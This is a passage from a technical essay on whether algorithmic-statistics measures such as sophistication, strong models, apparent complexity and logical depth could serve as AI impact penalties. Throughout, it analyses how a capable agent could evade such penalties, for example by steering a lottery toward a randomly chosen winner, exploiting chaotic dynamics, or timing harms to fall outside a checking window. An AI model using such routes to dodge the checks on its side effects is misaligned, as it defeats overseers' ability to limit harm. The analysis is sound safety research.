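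How much steering does version B allow? Suppose the agent wants the outcome to fall in some target set G inside S, and G contains a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the members. For a target that one member in a thousand would hit, d is about 10, and for one in a million it is about 20. Someone who has S can describe an outcome y in G in two steps. They first describe G, which takes K(G|S) bits, and then give the position of y in G, which takes log|G| = log|S| − d bits. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so

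K(y|S) ≤ K(G|S) + log|S| − d + O(1)

Putting this into the definition of the deficiency gives

δ(y|S) ≥ d − K(G|S) − O(1)

The penalty for hitting a target is therefore at least its rarity in bits minus the bits needed to name it.

By this inequality, version B can detect an agent that steers towards outcomes that are both rare and simple to name. The inequality doesn't guarantee detection when the target takes many bits to name. Suppose the agent rigs a lottery in which one of about a million tickets wins, so that each ticket has a rarity of 20 bits. If it makes ticket number 1 win, naming the target takes perhaps 5 bits, so the penalty is at least 15. If it picks a ticket with no special number, naming the target may take 30 bits, about 20 for the number and the others for the rest of the program. The lower bound is then −10, which is no constraint. If the agent chooses the number at random,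 the rigged draw looks just like an honest one, and the true penalty is close to zero.

The outcome might also record who holds which ticket. A program could then specify the target by its owner instead of its number, which takes about 10 bits if there are 1,000 players and 20 if there are a million. So the agent's penalty would be about 10 bits for enriching one of 1,000 players and zero for enriching one of a million, since an honest lottery with a million players also makes one of them rich.

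A measure that compares probabilities would detect this. If the winning ticket is one of Armstrong and Levinstein's variables, the AI raises the chance that the favored ticket wins from one in a million to near certainty. Their penalty, the largest such difference, is then close to its maximum of 1. Algorithmic statistics was attractive partly because it works on a single object without a distribution over alternatives. In the lottery this is a drawback, because a single typical outcome carries no sign that somebody chose it. Averaging version B over the agent's predictions does not help, since every outcome the agent predicts is typical.

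Naming a target takes fewer bits if somebody has specified it in advance. The score in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* relies on this. It starts with a set of outcomes that are rare but still valid for the task, and compares how often a system reaches the set with how often a reference distribution would:

score = (the system's probability of reaching the set) / (the set's reference probability) − 1

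A system that always hits a one-in-a-million target set scores about a million, however complicated the set is. Version B has no such list of targets and can detect only those that a short program could pick out using S. There is no reason to expect these to include all the outcomes people most fear.

### Detail that grows into structure

So far, both versions have compared descriptions of the world at one time, but a change that counts as noise at that time may determine something much larger later. The doubling map, one of the simplest chaotic systems, shows how. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1, and at each step it doubles x and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crosses the point. For example, 0.0110 becomes 0.110, then 0.10. The 50th digit today is therefore the first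 digit after 49 steps.

Suppose a storm will bring down a power line at step 49 if the first digit is then 1, and miss it if the digit is 0. If the line fails, the number of households without power rises from 100 to 200. An agent can decide which happens by flipping the 50th digit today, which changes x by less than one part in a quadrillion. Since the digits of x are random, the altered state is as typical as the original, so both versions give a penalty of zero if they are applied only to today's state. If version B is instead applied to the households at step 49, with the set of 100-outage strings, it gives the failed line a penalty of M. An agent would need to measure x to 50 binary digits to use this trick on purpose, so the concern applies to very capable agents.

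In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* on AXRP, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes chaos in much the same way. The first 10 bits of a system's state may depend on the first 11 bits one step earlier, the first 12 bits two steps earlier, and so on. He regards an abstraction as a summary of a system that keeps the information relevant far away, while noise wipes out the rest. On that view, whether a detail matters depends on where its effects go. The minimal sufficient statistic of a single state depends only on how compactly a program can describe that state, not on the state's future effects.

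A measure that looks ahead will still miss effects that appear after the last step it checks. If it checked the first 10 digits at step 30, it would miss the flipped digit, which would be in 20th place by then. Naiff and Goel discuss the general problem. To evaluate an action, the agent can predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for a fixed number of steps, and compare this with doing nothing from the start. The window has to be long enough to include delayed effects, because the measure doesn't count anything that happens after it ends. The penalty would therefore give the agent a reason to choose plans whose effects arrive just after the window closes.

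A single check far in the future has the opposite fault. An agent could cause a blackout at step 10, restore power by step 40 and get no penalty at step 49 if the blackout left no lasting effect. But a blackout can do plenty of harm before it ends, so the measure has to check several times or treat the whole history as one long string. Some temporary changes are harmless, and designers may even want the agent to undo them, as in Naiff and Goel's example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it again.

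Scoring whole histories also makes repeated steering easier to detect. Suppose the same ticket wins the lottery ten weeks in a row. Each draw may look typical on its own, but over all ten weeks the target has a rarity of 200 bits, and describing it takes only the original 30 bits plus a few more to say that the result repeats, so the penalty is at least about 165 bits. An agent that favored a different ticket each week would avoid this penalty, because each new ticket would add as many bits to the target's description as to its rarity.

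Chance becomes a problem again over longer histories. Given enough time, even a careful plan disturbs the 50th digit, so the line fails under about half of all plans, whatever the agent intends. If the line survives in the baseline, version B with the set S assigns the penalty M to every plan under which it fails. The designers could avoid this by choosing a distribution P that gives each outcome a probability of one half. A careful agent would then no longer be punished for bad luck, but an agent could also deliberately make the line fail for a penalty of at most about one bit.

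## Does the minimal sufficient statistic describe the object at hand?

Suppose somebody digitises an old gramophone record, distorted by dust and scratches, and gets a string x. Vereshchagin and Shen use this example to describe what we would hope to get by splitting x into a model and an index. The model would specify the original performance and the general character of the noise, such as its intensity and spectrum, while the index would specify the exact noise. If this model were the minimal sufficient statistic of x, sound restoration would be a special case of finding that statistic. An impact measure needs the same kind of separation for the state of the world.

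One theorem seems to support this hope. If the structure function drops steeply just before it meets the line a + h = K(x), then any two models at the meeting point contain the same information, in the sense that a short program computes either one from the other. Two restorers who each found a minimal sufficient statistic of the same record would therefore agree. Unfortunately, Vereshchagin and Shen also prove that the information they agreed on would have very little to do with the record.

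### A list that supplies a model for every string

For any number m, we can run all programs of at most m bits in parallel and add each new output to a list when a program halts. The list eventually contains every string of complexity at most m. Let Ωₘ be the number of strings on the finished list. Ωₘ is roughly 2ᵐ, so writing it down takes about m bits.

Ωₘ cannot be described in much less than m bits. Anyone who knew it could run the programs until Ωₘ strings had appeared, at which point the list would be complete, and then print the first string not on it. That string has complexity above m, so describing Ωₘ must take about m bits too. Ωₘ also settles the halting problem, the question of which programs ever stop, for programs a few bits shorter than m, because any of them still running soon after the list is complete will run forever.

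We can write Ωₘ as a sum of powers of two, largest first, and cut the list into blocks of those sizes. If Ωₘ were 13, which is 8 + 4 + 1, the first eight strings to appear would form one block, the next four another, and the last string a third. Vereshchagin and Shen call the block that contains x a standard description of x. A block of 2ʲ strings takes about m − j bits to specify, because the leading m − j bits of Ωₘ fix where it starts and ends. The index of x within the block takes j bits, so the two-part code has about m bits. For any x, if m is K(x), the block is a sufficient statistic of x.

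For every model of x, there is a standard description that is no more complex and gives a two-part code no longer than the model's, up to logarithmic terms. But a standard description contains almost nothing specific to x. The leading i bits of Ωₘ are equivalent to Ωᵢ, so a standard description of complexity i carries the same information as Ωᵢ, the number of strings of complexity at most i, which does not depend on x. Vereshchagin and Shen admit that this "looks like a failure", since somebody who started with two old recordings might extract the same information from both.

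Vereshchagin (2010), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, points out that any two minimal models of about the same complexity i are both equivalent to Ωᵢ, even if they model unrelated strings. A short program can therefore compute either model from the other.

Suppose a model S of complexity i contains the performance, and the performance has nothing to do with the halting problem. By a theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi, x then has another model that gives an equally short code and is simpler than S by at least the number of bits needed to convert between S and Ωᵢ. S is therefore not minimal. With the simpler model, information about the music moves to the index, where the scratches are also encoded. The performance could stay in the minimal statistic only if it encoded the answers to a great many halting problems.

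*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* interprets the structure function as a way to characterise strings whose shortest programs run for an astronomically long time. That property is interesting, but it isn't what a sound engineer or an impact measure needs.

### What would version A measure?

Version A counts the bits needed to convert between the baseline's minimal statistic S and the outcome's minimal statistic T. If S and T have the same complexity, both are equivalent to the same halting-problem number, so the penalty is close to zero even if the two situations have nothing in common.

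If the complexities differ, the penalty depends only on the difference. Suppose S is equivalent to Ωᵢ and T to Ωⱼ, where j is larger than i. A short program computes Ωᵢ from Ωⱼ, because Ωᵢ is equivalent to the leading i bits. Going the other way requires the remaining j − i bits. So, up to logarithmic terms,

R_A ≈ |K(S) − K(T)|

Version A would compare how much structure two worlds have and ignore what the structure is. If the world's institutions contained a million bits of structure, an agent could replace them with a million bits of something else with almost no penalty. This problem did not show up in the example of the households without electricity because the structure there is only about 10 bits, no larger than the error terms.

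Version B, which tests whether the outcome is a typical member of S, has a milder form of the problem. If S is a block of the list, an outcome can get a low penalty just because its program halted during the same stretch of the search as the baseline's, and it need not share the baseline's properties. By the inequality in the previous section, if the baseline is typical of S and has a property that takes 20 bits to define, at least about one in a million members of S must have that property, but the rest may all lack it.

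### Halves and tolerances

Even without the halting problem, the choice of model can be arbitrary. Vereshchagin and Shen take a random n-bit string and consider two models of it. One is the set of all n-bit strings that share its left half, and the other is the set of all those that share its right half. Each model takes n/2 bits to specify, and locating the string within it takes another n/2, so both are sufficient, but they contain completely different information.

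Neither model is minimal, since the set of all n-bit strings is also sufficient and far simpler. But no general method can compute the minimum, so a practical method might stop at either of these models. If it returned the left-half model for the baseline and the right-half model for an identical outcome, version A would assign a penalty of n/2 bits even though nothing had changed.

The minimal statistic can also be hard to define. Some strings lose their structure suddenly at one particular tolerance, but Vereshchagin constructs strings that have no such threshold, because their curves leave the line at a very slight angle. The string has complexity k, and its simplest models waste α bits, where α is much smaller than k. If we tolerate ε wasted bits, the minimal model has a complexity of about

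k − ε × k/α

If k is 1,000,000 and α is 1,000, each extra bit of tolerance removes 1,000 bits of structure. The string has 900,000 bits of structure at a tolerance of 100 bits, 500,000 at 500, and almost none at 1,000. Vereshchagin's theorem holds only up to some multiple of log k, and log k is about 20 here, so the error term alone can change the amount of structure by tens of thousands of bits.

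### Restricting the models

One repair is to decide in advance which sets may serve as models, which can exclude the blocks of the list. For example, the class might contain only Hamming balls, each the set of all strings that differ from some central string in at most r places. This would suit a message sent through a channel that flips up to r bits.

Much of the theory still holds under the restriction. Vereshchagin and Shen require that a program can list the sets in the class, that the class includes the set of all n-bit strings, and that smaller sets from the class can cover any larger one without much waste. Under these conditions, the models that give the shortest codes still fit about as well as any in the class. The curve can still take any shape it could before, but the error term in that theorem grows from about log n to about √(n log n). For a string of a million bits, ignoring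 constants, this is an increase from about 20 bits to about 4,500.

*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* argues that any useful split needs substantial limits of this kind, because a class that contains every finite set can't fail. It gives a near-optimal code for every string that could plausibly occur in the physical world, so we learn nothing about a particular string from its success. We do learn something about a string when a narrower class, which could have failed, compresses it. For example, Markov chains of a fixed order predict each bit from the few bits before it. In the long run, they capture almost no regularity in the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on written in a row, even though a short program can print that sequence.

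However, a restricted model class can miss simple structure. Vereshchagin and Shen prove this for Hamming balls by choosing an easily specified set E whose members are spread so evenly that no ball of a certain radius contains more than n of them. E is a simple, sufficient model for a typical member x. But given any ball of that radius that contains x, about log n more bits single out x among the members of E inside it, so specifying the ball must take nearly K(x) bits. A measure restricted to Hamming balls would therefore count almost all of x as structure.

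*Orbits as Strong Models* shows that other choices of class have the same problem. It studies models based on symmetry, which group two strings together if an allowed transformation turns one into the other. If the transformations are all the ways of reordering a string's positions, each model is the set of strings with a given number of ones, as in the household example. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of n-bit strings, and a class small enough to search contains only a tiny fraction of them. The paper proves that for every such class, if a program can check which sets belong to it, some strings have a very simple sufficient model outside the class. Under that class, nearly all the information in these strings then counts as structure. So if a search of the class finds no good model, we can conclude that the string has little structure of that type, but not that it is random.

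For an impact measure, this repair also brings back the question of who chooses the grouping, because whoever picks the class of models has to know at least what type of structure is worth detecting.

### Strong models

A second repair keeps all finite sets as candidates but uses a stricter notion of having the same information. Vereshchagin motivates it with a string x made of two parts. The first part, y, has 2k bits and complexity k, and every model of y with at most 2ᵏ members takes about k bits to specify. The second part is k random bits. The natural model of x is the set of all strings of the same length that start with y. Adding every string of that length with complexity below k at most doubles the size of this set. The enlarged set still takes only about k bits to specify, because a short program can compute both y and the added strings from k bits of halting information. So the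 enlarged set is also a minimal sufficient statistic.

The enlarged set is an odd restoration of x, because the strings added to it have nothing to do with y. Still, short programs convert each set into the other, so by the usual measure the two sets contain the same information.

However, some of these programs halt only on certain inputs. The total conditional complexity CT(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that turns y into x and halts on every input. Because the program must always halt, CT(x|y) is never much smaller than K(x|y), and it can be far larger. In Vereshchagin's example, converting between the two sets in at least one direction takes a total program of about k/2 bits or more.

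A strong model of x is a model S for which CT(S|x) is small. The set of strings with exactly 100 ones is a strong model of each of its members, since a program can count the ones in any string and return the set of strings with that many ones. The obvious program for computing a standard description runs the list until its input x appears, so it never halts if x has complexity above m.

Alexey Milovanov proved that this problem is unavoidable for some strings. Vereshchagin and Shen present the theorem with an example, a string x of length 4k that consists of a string y much like Vereshchagin's followed by 2k random bits. The set of strings that start with y is a strong model with about k bits of structure and 2k bits of noise. But no standard description of about that complexity and size is strong, because any total program that computes one from x needs a number of bits proportional to k.

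Strong models are essentially the cells of simple partitions. A short total program assigns a set to every possible string, and grouping strings by the set they receive divides them into classes that don't overlap. A short program can compute this whole division. Conversely, a program that is given the division can look up the class of any string. A partition of possible states is a coarse-graining, which is what an impact measure needs. A single rule has to classify every possible state of the world, including those that never occur, so the designer can't tailor it to one state.

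Strong models also make the restored record well defined. Let A be a strong minimal sufficient statistic of x, and let B be any other sufficient statistic of x, such as one that removes only some of the scratches. Vereshchagin and Shen present a theorem that a short total program computes A from B, without the original recording. Similarly, in classical statistics, a minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

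The proof starts with the short total program p that computes A from x. p must also output A on a sizeable share of B's members, or else x would be untypical of B. Suppose the share is at least one in a thousand. Then at most a thousand sets can be that common among the outputs. A second program can run p on every member of B, list these common outputs, and pick out A with about 10 more bits. This program always halts because p does.

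Version A would need two changes to benefit from this. Using strong models alone is not enough, because a strong minimal statistic of complexity i is still equivalent to Ωᵢ if we allow programs that sometimes fail to halt. The measure would also have to count total programs:

R_A = max { CT(T|S), CT(S|T) }

Even then, changes that are simple to describe would get a low penalty. Doubling the number of outages still takes only a few bits to describe, since a program that doubles the number of ones can halt on every input.

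### Strange strings

The second repair fails for strings that have no good strong models. Vereshchagin and Shen call a string normal if, at every level of complexity, its strong models are about as good as its other models, and strange otherwise.

In their example, x has n bits and a complexity of 2n/3. One sufficient model of x takes n/3 bits to specify and leaves an index of n/3 bits. Here they call a model strong if a total program of at most n/3 bits computes it from x. Even with this generous allowance, the strong models are much worse. The table gives the length of the shortest index when n is three million, ignoring logarithmic terms.

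| Bits allowed for the model | Shortest index with any model | Shortest index with a strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

If we allow any model, x has a million bits of structure and a million bits of noise. If we allow only strong models, the two-part code is a million bits longer than necessary unless the model is {x} itself, so all two million bits count as structure. With a string like this as the baseline, version A would again penalise changes that nobody cares about.

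Strange strings are rare among all strings, but Vereshchagin and Shen also construct sets in which almost every member is strange. These sets are complicated, and the one in the example above takes about n/3 bits to specify. A set that takes only a few bits to specify is automatically a strong model, because a program can ignore its input and print the set. Strings drawn from simple random processes are therefore almost always normal, and *Orbits as Strong Models* describes normal strings as the common case.

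Milovanov also proved that a strong minimal sufficient statistic for a normal string is normal, up to an error of about √n log n. Removing the noise from a normal object should therefore not leave a strange one. Vereshchagin and Shen left open whether the simplest strong model of a strange string is unique, even approximately. If it is not, two correct calculations of an object's structure could disagree.

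Strong models also leave the problem of tolerance unsolved. Normal strings exist for every allowed shape of the curve, up to an error of about √(n log n). Some have curves that leave the line at a slight angle, so their amount of structure still depends heavily on how many wasted bits the designers accept. The repair works best for a normal string whose curve meets the line sharply. Such a string has a definite strong statistic that describes it, and the statistic belongs to a partition that a short program can compute. That partition may not separate the states people care about, since it is chosen only for being simple and compressing the string well.

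## What counts as structure in a world with simple laws?

Even if every state of the world had a well-defined structure, there might be very little of it. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette met this problem in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), while studying how cream mixes with coffee. A cup with a layer of cream on top is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup. Halfway through, the tendrils of cream in the coffee take much longer to describe. Entropy can't measure this rise and fall in complexity, because it increases throughout the mixing. Sophistication seemed more promising because it is low for both very regular strings and random ones, but they concluded that it never becomes large in a system like the coffee cup.

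### Why sophistication stays low

Aaronson's 2011 blog post *The First Law of Complexodynamics* begins with systems without randomness. A program can compute the state after t steps from the starting state, the rule and t. If the starting state and the rule are simple, only t needs more bits as time passes. It needs about log t bits, which is about 30 after a billion steps. The complexity of the whole state is then at most about 30 bits plus a constant, and its structure can't be larger than that.

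In a random system the complexity can be large because a description of the state has to include the results of the coin tosses, but these results end up in the index. Let P be a short program that tosses coins and outputs an n-bit string, and let P(x) be the probability that it outputs x. The model S is the set of all outputs about as probable as x, such as those outputs y for which −log P(y) rounds to the same whole number k as −log P(x). A program can list S by running P on every possible sequence of tosses, adding up the probability of each output, and keeping the outputs for which −log P(y) rounds to k. This program needs only P, n and k, so describing S takes O(log n) bits more than describing P.

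Each member of S has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, and these probabilities add up to at most 1, so S has at most about 2ᵏ members and a k-bit index is enough to identify any one of them. The string x is almost certainly typical of S, since a random draw has a deficiency above c with probability at most 2⁻ᶜ. The sophistication of x is therefore almost never more than the length of P plus O(log n).

The example of households without electricity fits this pattern. Suppose that under P, each of 1,000 households independently loses power with probability 0.1. Two outcomes are equally probable exactly when they have the same number of outages. For a string with 100 ones, S is therefore the set of all strings with 100 ones, which is the minimal sufficient statistic found earlier.

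Changing how the theory handles the tolerance makes no difference. Coarse sophistication adds the tolerance to the structure and takes the smallest total, min (c + soph_c(x)). This removes the sudden jumps that a small change in tolerance can cause, but the total stays low because S is simple and describing x with it wastes few bits.

The argument assumes that P halts on every sequence of tosses, since otherwise the program that lists S might run forever. Vereshchagin and Shen's bound on strings without a good model does not require this assumption. The bound is about 2⁻ᵅ times a factor polynomial in n, so for a trillion-bit state and α = 1,000, it is about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ even if that factor is n⁵.

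Levin's result explains this, because such a string must contain about α bits of information about the halting problem, and a random process has about a 2^−α chance of producing them.

In *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2010) obtained a similar result even for processes that no program can compute, as long as they are stationary, meaning that their statistics don't change over time. They measured effective complexity, a close relative of sophistication that uses probability distributions as models. For almost every long output of n bits, it is at most about log n. Their model is the set of all n-bit strings that a standard compression method shortens to below a certain length, so specifying it takes only n and that length. The theorem does allow a description that uses the model to be longer than the shortest possible description by a small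 fixed share of n. For a million bits and a share of 1%, that is 10,000 bits, which could hide quite a lot of structure.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, who introduced effective complexity, remarked that without further conditions "every entity would come out simple!" They proposed using the observer's prior knowledge of the object to restrict the models.

### What happens to the two impact measures?

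None of these authors discuss impact measures, so the consequences for versions A and B are inferred from their results. Suppose our world began in a simple state and has followed simple, partly random laws ever since. The start does seem to have been simple. In a podcast episode on the origin of complexity, Carroll says that, at large scales, a few numbers for temperature, density and expansion rate completely describe the universe one second after the Big Bang.

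The structure of today's world is then the laws, the starting state and the time elapsed. Even in Planck times, a very small unit, the age of the universe takes only about 200 bits to write down. Carroll says a description of today's universe would also have to cover galaxies, stars, life and books. The two-part code puts all of these in the index, along with the positions of the air molecules.

The baseline and the outcome come from the same laws over the same length of time, so they have almost the same structure. Version A's penalty is therefore close to zero whether the agent paints cars or covers the planet with factories. Version B can use the probability distribution that the laws define. But the agent's computer is a physical system, so whatever the agent does is also an output of those laws. By the bound on random draws, the chance that history leads to a state with a deficiency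 above 20 bits is less than one in a million, so Version B would almost never penalise anything that actually happened.

Describing only the Earth instead of the whole universe adds little structure. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that a program that always halts can't turn a string with a simple, well-fitting model into one without such a model, except to the extent that the program is long. A program that cuts one region out of the universe has to specify the region's location. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 270 bits, so the Earth can have only a few hundred bits more structure than the whole universe, and everything that distinguishes it from other possible planets still counts as noise.

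Cities are not random in the everyday sense, since they have many regularities that a short description would use. But for a program with unlimited time, the laws of physics already account for those regularities, leaving only the record of which accidents happened to be described.

### The coffee simulation

Instead of sophistication, Aaronson and colleagues used what they call apparent complexity:

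apparent complexity of x = H(f(x))

Here f is a smoothing function that blurs x, and H is a measure of entropy, such as Kolmogorov complexity. A random string has high entropy, but blurring evens it out, so its apparent complexity is low.

The paper's simulated cup is a square grid of cells, with a one for cream and a zero for coffee, and the top half starts full of cream. The pictures show a 100 by 100 grid. In the interacting version, each step swaps two neighbouring cells with different contents. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of particles can share a cell.

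To smooth the picture, they replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it and rounded the averages to three levels: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so they estimated it by compressing the smoothed grid with gzip, a common compression program, and measuring the file size. They used the compressed size of the original grid to estimate entropy. In both versions of the cup, entropy rose, while complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the width of the grid.

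Part of this peak came from the rounding. Where cream shades gradually into coffee, some row lies near the boundary between two levels, so tiny fluctuations determine which level each of its cells is rounded to. The compressed file then has to record a ragged border created by the rounding. To reduce this effect, the researchers used seven levels and changed any cell within one level of its row's most common value to that value. The non-interacting cup's complexity then flattened to a lower value, but the interacting cup kept its peak.

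For the non-interacting cup they also proved that the complexity stays low. Each cream particle takes a random walk, so a program can calculate the expected amount of cream in every cell from the grid's width n and the time t. Divide the grid into squares of L by L cells and color each with one of G shades according to how much cream it holds. That amount is a sum of independent yes-or-no variables, which rarely strays far from its expected value. The probability that it is off by more than L²/G, the width of one shade, is less than

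2 exp(−L²/(3G²))

If L is well above G√(3 ln(2n²)), then at any given time probably none of the squares is off by that much. Once the squares have been corrected by at most one shade each, a program of log n + log t + O(1) bits can draw the whole picture from n and t. With ten shades and a grid a million cells wide, L has to be well above 92. On the 100-by-100 grid, L has to be well above 54, which is more than half the width of the cup, so the proof is useful only for much larger grids.

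The peak for the interacting cup was a mistake. Aaronson reported in a blog post, also called *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, that the probability theorist Brent Werness had found the error a few days after the paper went online. The peak probably came from rounding effects that the correction had not removed. The interacting cup never becomes complex either, because the bound for the non-interacting cup also applies to it. This follows from work on the symmetric exclusion process, in which randomly moving particles can't share a cell. Liggett (2007), in *Distributional Limits for the Symmetric Exclusion Process*, shows that the number of particles in a region has the same distribution as a sum of independent yes-or-no variables.

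So diffusion alone does not produce tendrils. Carroll had suspected this in 2011, when he commented under Aaronson's first post that an undisturbed cup probably stays simple and that he had used a spoon for his photograph. After the correction, Aaronson suggested a different model, in which the tip of a cream tendril wanders at random through the coffee and leaves a trail.

Another candidate, the Ising model, came up in the comments on Aaronson's later post. It describes a magnet as a grid of atoms that tend to point the same way as their neighbours. At its critical temperature, the grid forms patches of every size, and smoothing removes only the small ones. Aaronson thought the apparent complexity of this state was almost certainly large, though he had no proof. Yet a short random program can generate such a state, so its sophistication is low. An impact measure based on smoothed states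 could detect changes in the large patches, but one based on sophistication would treat the whole pattern as noise.

### Who chooses the smoothing?

Apparent complexity avoids the problem of simple laws by fixing the model in advance. For a given f, the model of x is the set of all states that look the same as x after smoothing:

S = {y : f(y) = f(x)}

This is a coarse-graining, like Armstrong's list of measurements, and somebody has to choose it. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that f might reflect the investigator's prejudices or the quirks of human eyesight, but they argue that physics makes some choices natural. Forces act between things that are close together in space, so averaging over neighbouring cells gives quantities with regular behaviour of their own, such as the density and pressure of a fluid, while averaging over particles with similar momentum would not. Physicists use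 Boltzmann's definition of entropy even though it depends on a similar choice.

This defence is reasonable for a cup of coffee but weaker for objects whose information lies in fine detail. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* replaces every 0 in a highly structured string with 01 and every 1 with 10, so that 00110 becomes 0101101001. Every stretch of the new string contains about as many ones as zeros, so smoothing makes it look uniform and the structure disappears. If an agent overwrote an archive stored in this code with different text in the same code, a smoothed description would show no change. Someone who knew the code could choose a better f, but would have to do this for every code. Sophistication doesn't require this choice, because the search for the best model covers all sets.

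The choice also determines which states count as complex. Ruijgrok (2026), in *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, returned to the coffee cup with a measure for smooth curves. Let f(x) now be the share of cream at height x. To approximate this curve by a staircase with a total error of ε takes about V(f)/ε steps, where

V(f) = ¼ (∫ |f′(x)|^½ dx)²

V is close to zero when the boundary between cream and coffee is nearly sharp. In a cup of height 1, it is ¼ for an even gradient from no cream at the bottom to pure cream at the top, and it returns to zero when the cup is fully mixed. So V rises and falls during ordinary diffusion. In the proof by Aaronson and colleagues, the gradient counts as simple throughout, because a program can calculate it from the elapsed time.

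Ruijgrok chose staircases because human eyes are good at detecting edges. For hearing, he would have used sums of waves, which make a sharp edge complex and a mixture of fifteen pure tones fairly simple. *On the Arrow of Time and Organized Complexity in the Universe* (2023) proposes a law of increasing complexity, and its definition of complexity also applies only relative to a chosen way of observing the system and a minimum level of precision.

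### Light cones and running time

Light-cone complexity, which Aaronson and colleagues take from Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, replaces smoothing with cause and effect. The past light cone of an event contains everything that could have influenced it, and the future light cone contains everything it could influence. The measure is the information that the two have in common:

H(past) + H(future) − H(past, future)

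A measure of the information shared between past and future is low if nothing much happens, and also if everything is so random that the past doesn't help predict the future. This resembles Wentworth's idea that an abstraction keeps the information that is relevant far away. But in a fully mixed cup where only one particle moves at each step, the future contains nearly the same random arrangement as the past, so the measure stays high though nothing interesting is happening. An impact measure of this kind would count random detail for as long as that detail lasted. Estimating it also takes a lot of computation, since the number of samples needed for a straightforward calculation grows exponentially with the number of time steps.

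The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring running time instead. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time that its shortest program takes to produce it. In a passage that Vereshchagin and Shen quote, he gives the example of a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating them. His final definition, for a tolerance of s bits, is

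D_s(x) = min { T(p) : p outputs x and |p| − K(p) < s }

where |p| is the length of the program p and T(p) is its running time. Programs that are much longer than their own shortest description don't count, which excludes a program that simply contains a compressible x and prints it.

Bennett regarded the human body as deep, and a gas or a perfect crystal as shallow. Depth might therefore identify things that took a long history to make, even in a world with simple laws. But it can miss complicated things that are quick to make. In reply to a comment on his 2011 post, Aaronson pointed out that once a program has the outlines of the cream tendrils, it can fill in the cells in nearly linear time. The outlines may take many bits to describe but little computation to produce, so the cup isn't deep. An agent could similarly rearrange a city in a complicated but easily computed way and leave the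 city's depth almost unchanged.

Depth and sophistication are closely related. Vereshchagin and Shen measure time on a scale whose i-th mark is the largest number that a program of i bits can output, so the marks grow faster than any computable function. On this scale, the trade-off between a program's length and its running time gives the same curve as the trade-off between a model's complexity and its fit, up to logarithmic terms. The whole history of the universe is short by this standard, which is another way to see why sophistication doesn't reflect it.

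### Limiting the time

The argument for low sophistication relies on a program that lists S by trying every sequence of coin tosses. If the system used a million tosses, the program would need 2^1,000,000 runs. The program is short, but no physical computer could finish running it, so the argument fails if running time is limited.

Aaronson's 2011 post proposes a definition with a time limit. It measures the structure in x by the length of the shortest program that, in about n log n steps, produces a nearly uniform random sample from a set S containing x. S must also be a set in which x looks typical to fast programs, meaning that no program with the same time limit, even given samples from S, can reconstruct x from fewer than log|S| − c bits.

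Both limits are necessary. Without the limit on sampling, a program could simulate the system from the start, and the structure would again be at most about log t. Without the limit on reconstruction, the measure would probably keep rising after the cup had mixed, because a fast program can sample only from an approximation of the right set, and a program with unlimited time could use the differences between the two sets to compress x.

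The sampling limit must also be too short for a full simulation of the system's history. Any practical limit is short enough for our world, since no computer inside the universe could replay all of it. Under such a limit, a description of the Earth could not consist only of the laws of physics and the date, and the model would have to include some of the regularities of forests and cities. Epiplexity, a more recent measure, also limits the model's running time.

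Aaronson conjectured that his time-limited measure would rise and then fall as coffee mixes, but he had no proof and expected the measure to be intractable even to approximate. He and his colleagues used smoothing in their simulation because they knew of no efficient way to estimate any version of sophistication, with or without a time limit.

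## Can the split be computed or approximated?

No program can split every string into structure and noise, but it is possible to search for better and better splits, and practical methods do so within a limited class of models. An impact measure that relied on such a search would inherit its errors, so it matters how large they are and whether their direction is known.

### What no program can compute

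We can estimate K(x) by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate is always an upper bound, and it eventually falls to K(x). But we can't tell when it has become exact, because shorter programs may still be running and the search doesn't show whether one of them will print x.

No method can compute K exactly. Suppose a program could. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The second program would need only the first program and the number one million, perhaps a few thousand bits in total, so the complexity of the string it printed would be far below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

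Vereshchagin and Vitányi use a similar argument for the structure function and its companions. The table shows which quantities a search can approach, and whether it approaches them from above or below.

| Quantity | From above | From below |
|---|---|---|
| K(x) | Yes | No |
| h_x(a), the shortest index | Yes | No |
| λ_x(a), the shortest two-part code | Yes | No |
| Randomness deficiency of x in one given model | No | Yes |
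| β_x(a), the best fit | No | No |

The best fit is the hardest to approximate because its estimate can move both ways. For any one model, the estimated deficiency rises as the search finds shorter descriptions of x. But the minimum over all models falls when the search finds a new model that fits better. For some strings, a procedure that only raises its estimate will always be off by at least a third of the string's length, n. For a procedure that only lowers its estimate, the unavoidable error is at least n/(log n)⁴, which is only about 6 bits for a million-bit string but eventually exceeds any logarithmic term.

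The minimal sufficient statistic lies where the curve first meets the line a + h = K(x), but knowing K(x) is not enough to find that point. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, even with K(x), no program can always tell whether the point lies more than n/(10 log n) bits to the left of a given a or more than that to the right. For a million-bit string, this margin is about 5,000 bits.

Andrei Muchnik found that if the curve meets the line sharply, a program given both K(x) and the complexity of the minimal statistic can compute almost the whole curve. The program lists the outputs of all programs of up to K(x) bits until x appears. By then, nearly every model simpler than the minimal statistic has also appeared, so the program can pick the best ones. For a million-bit string, the complexity of the minimal statistic takes about 20 bits to write down, but no general method can compute it.

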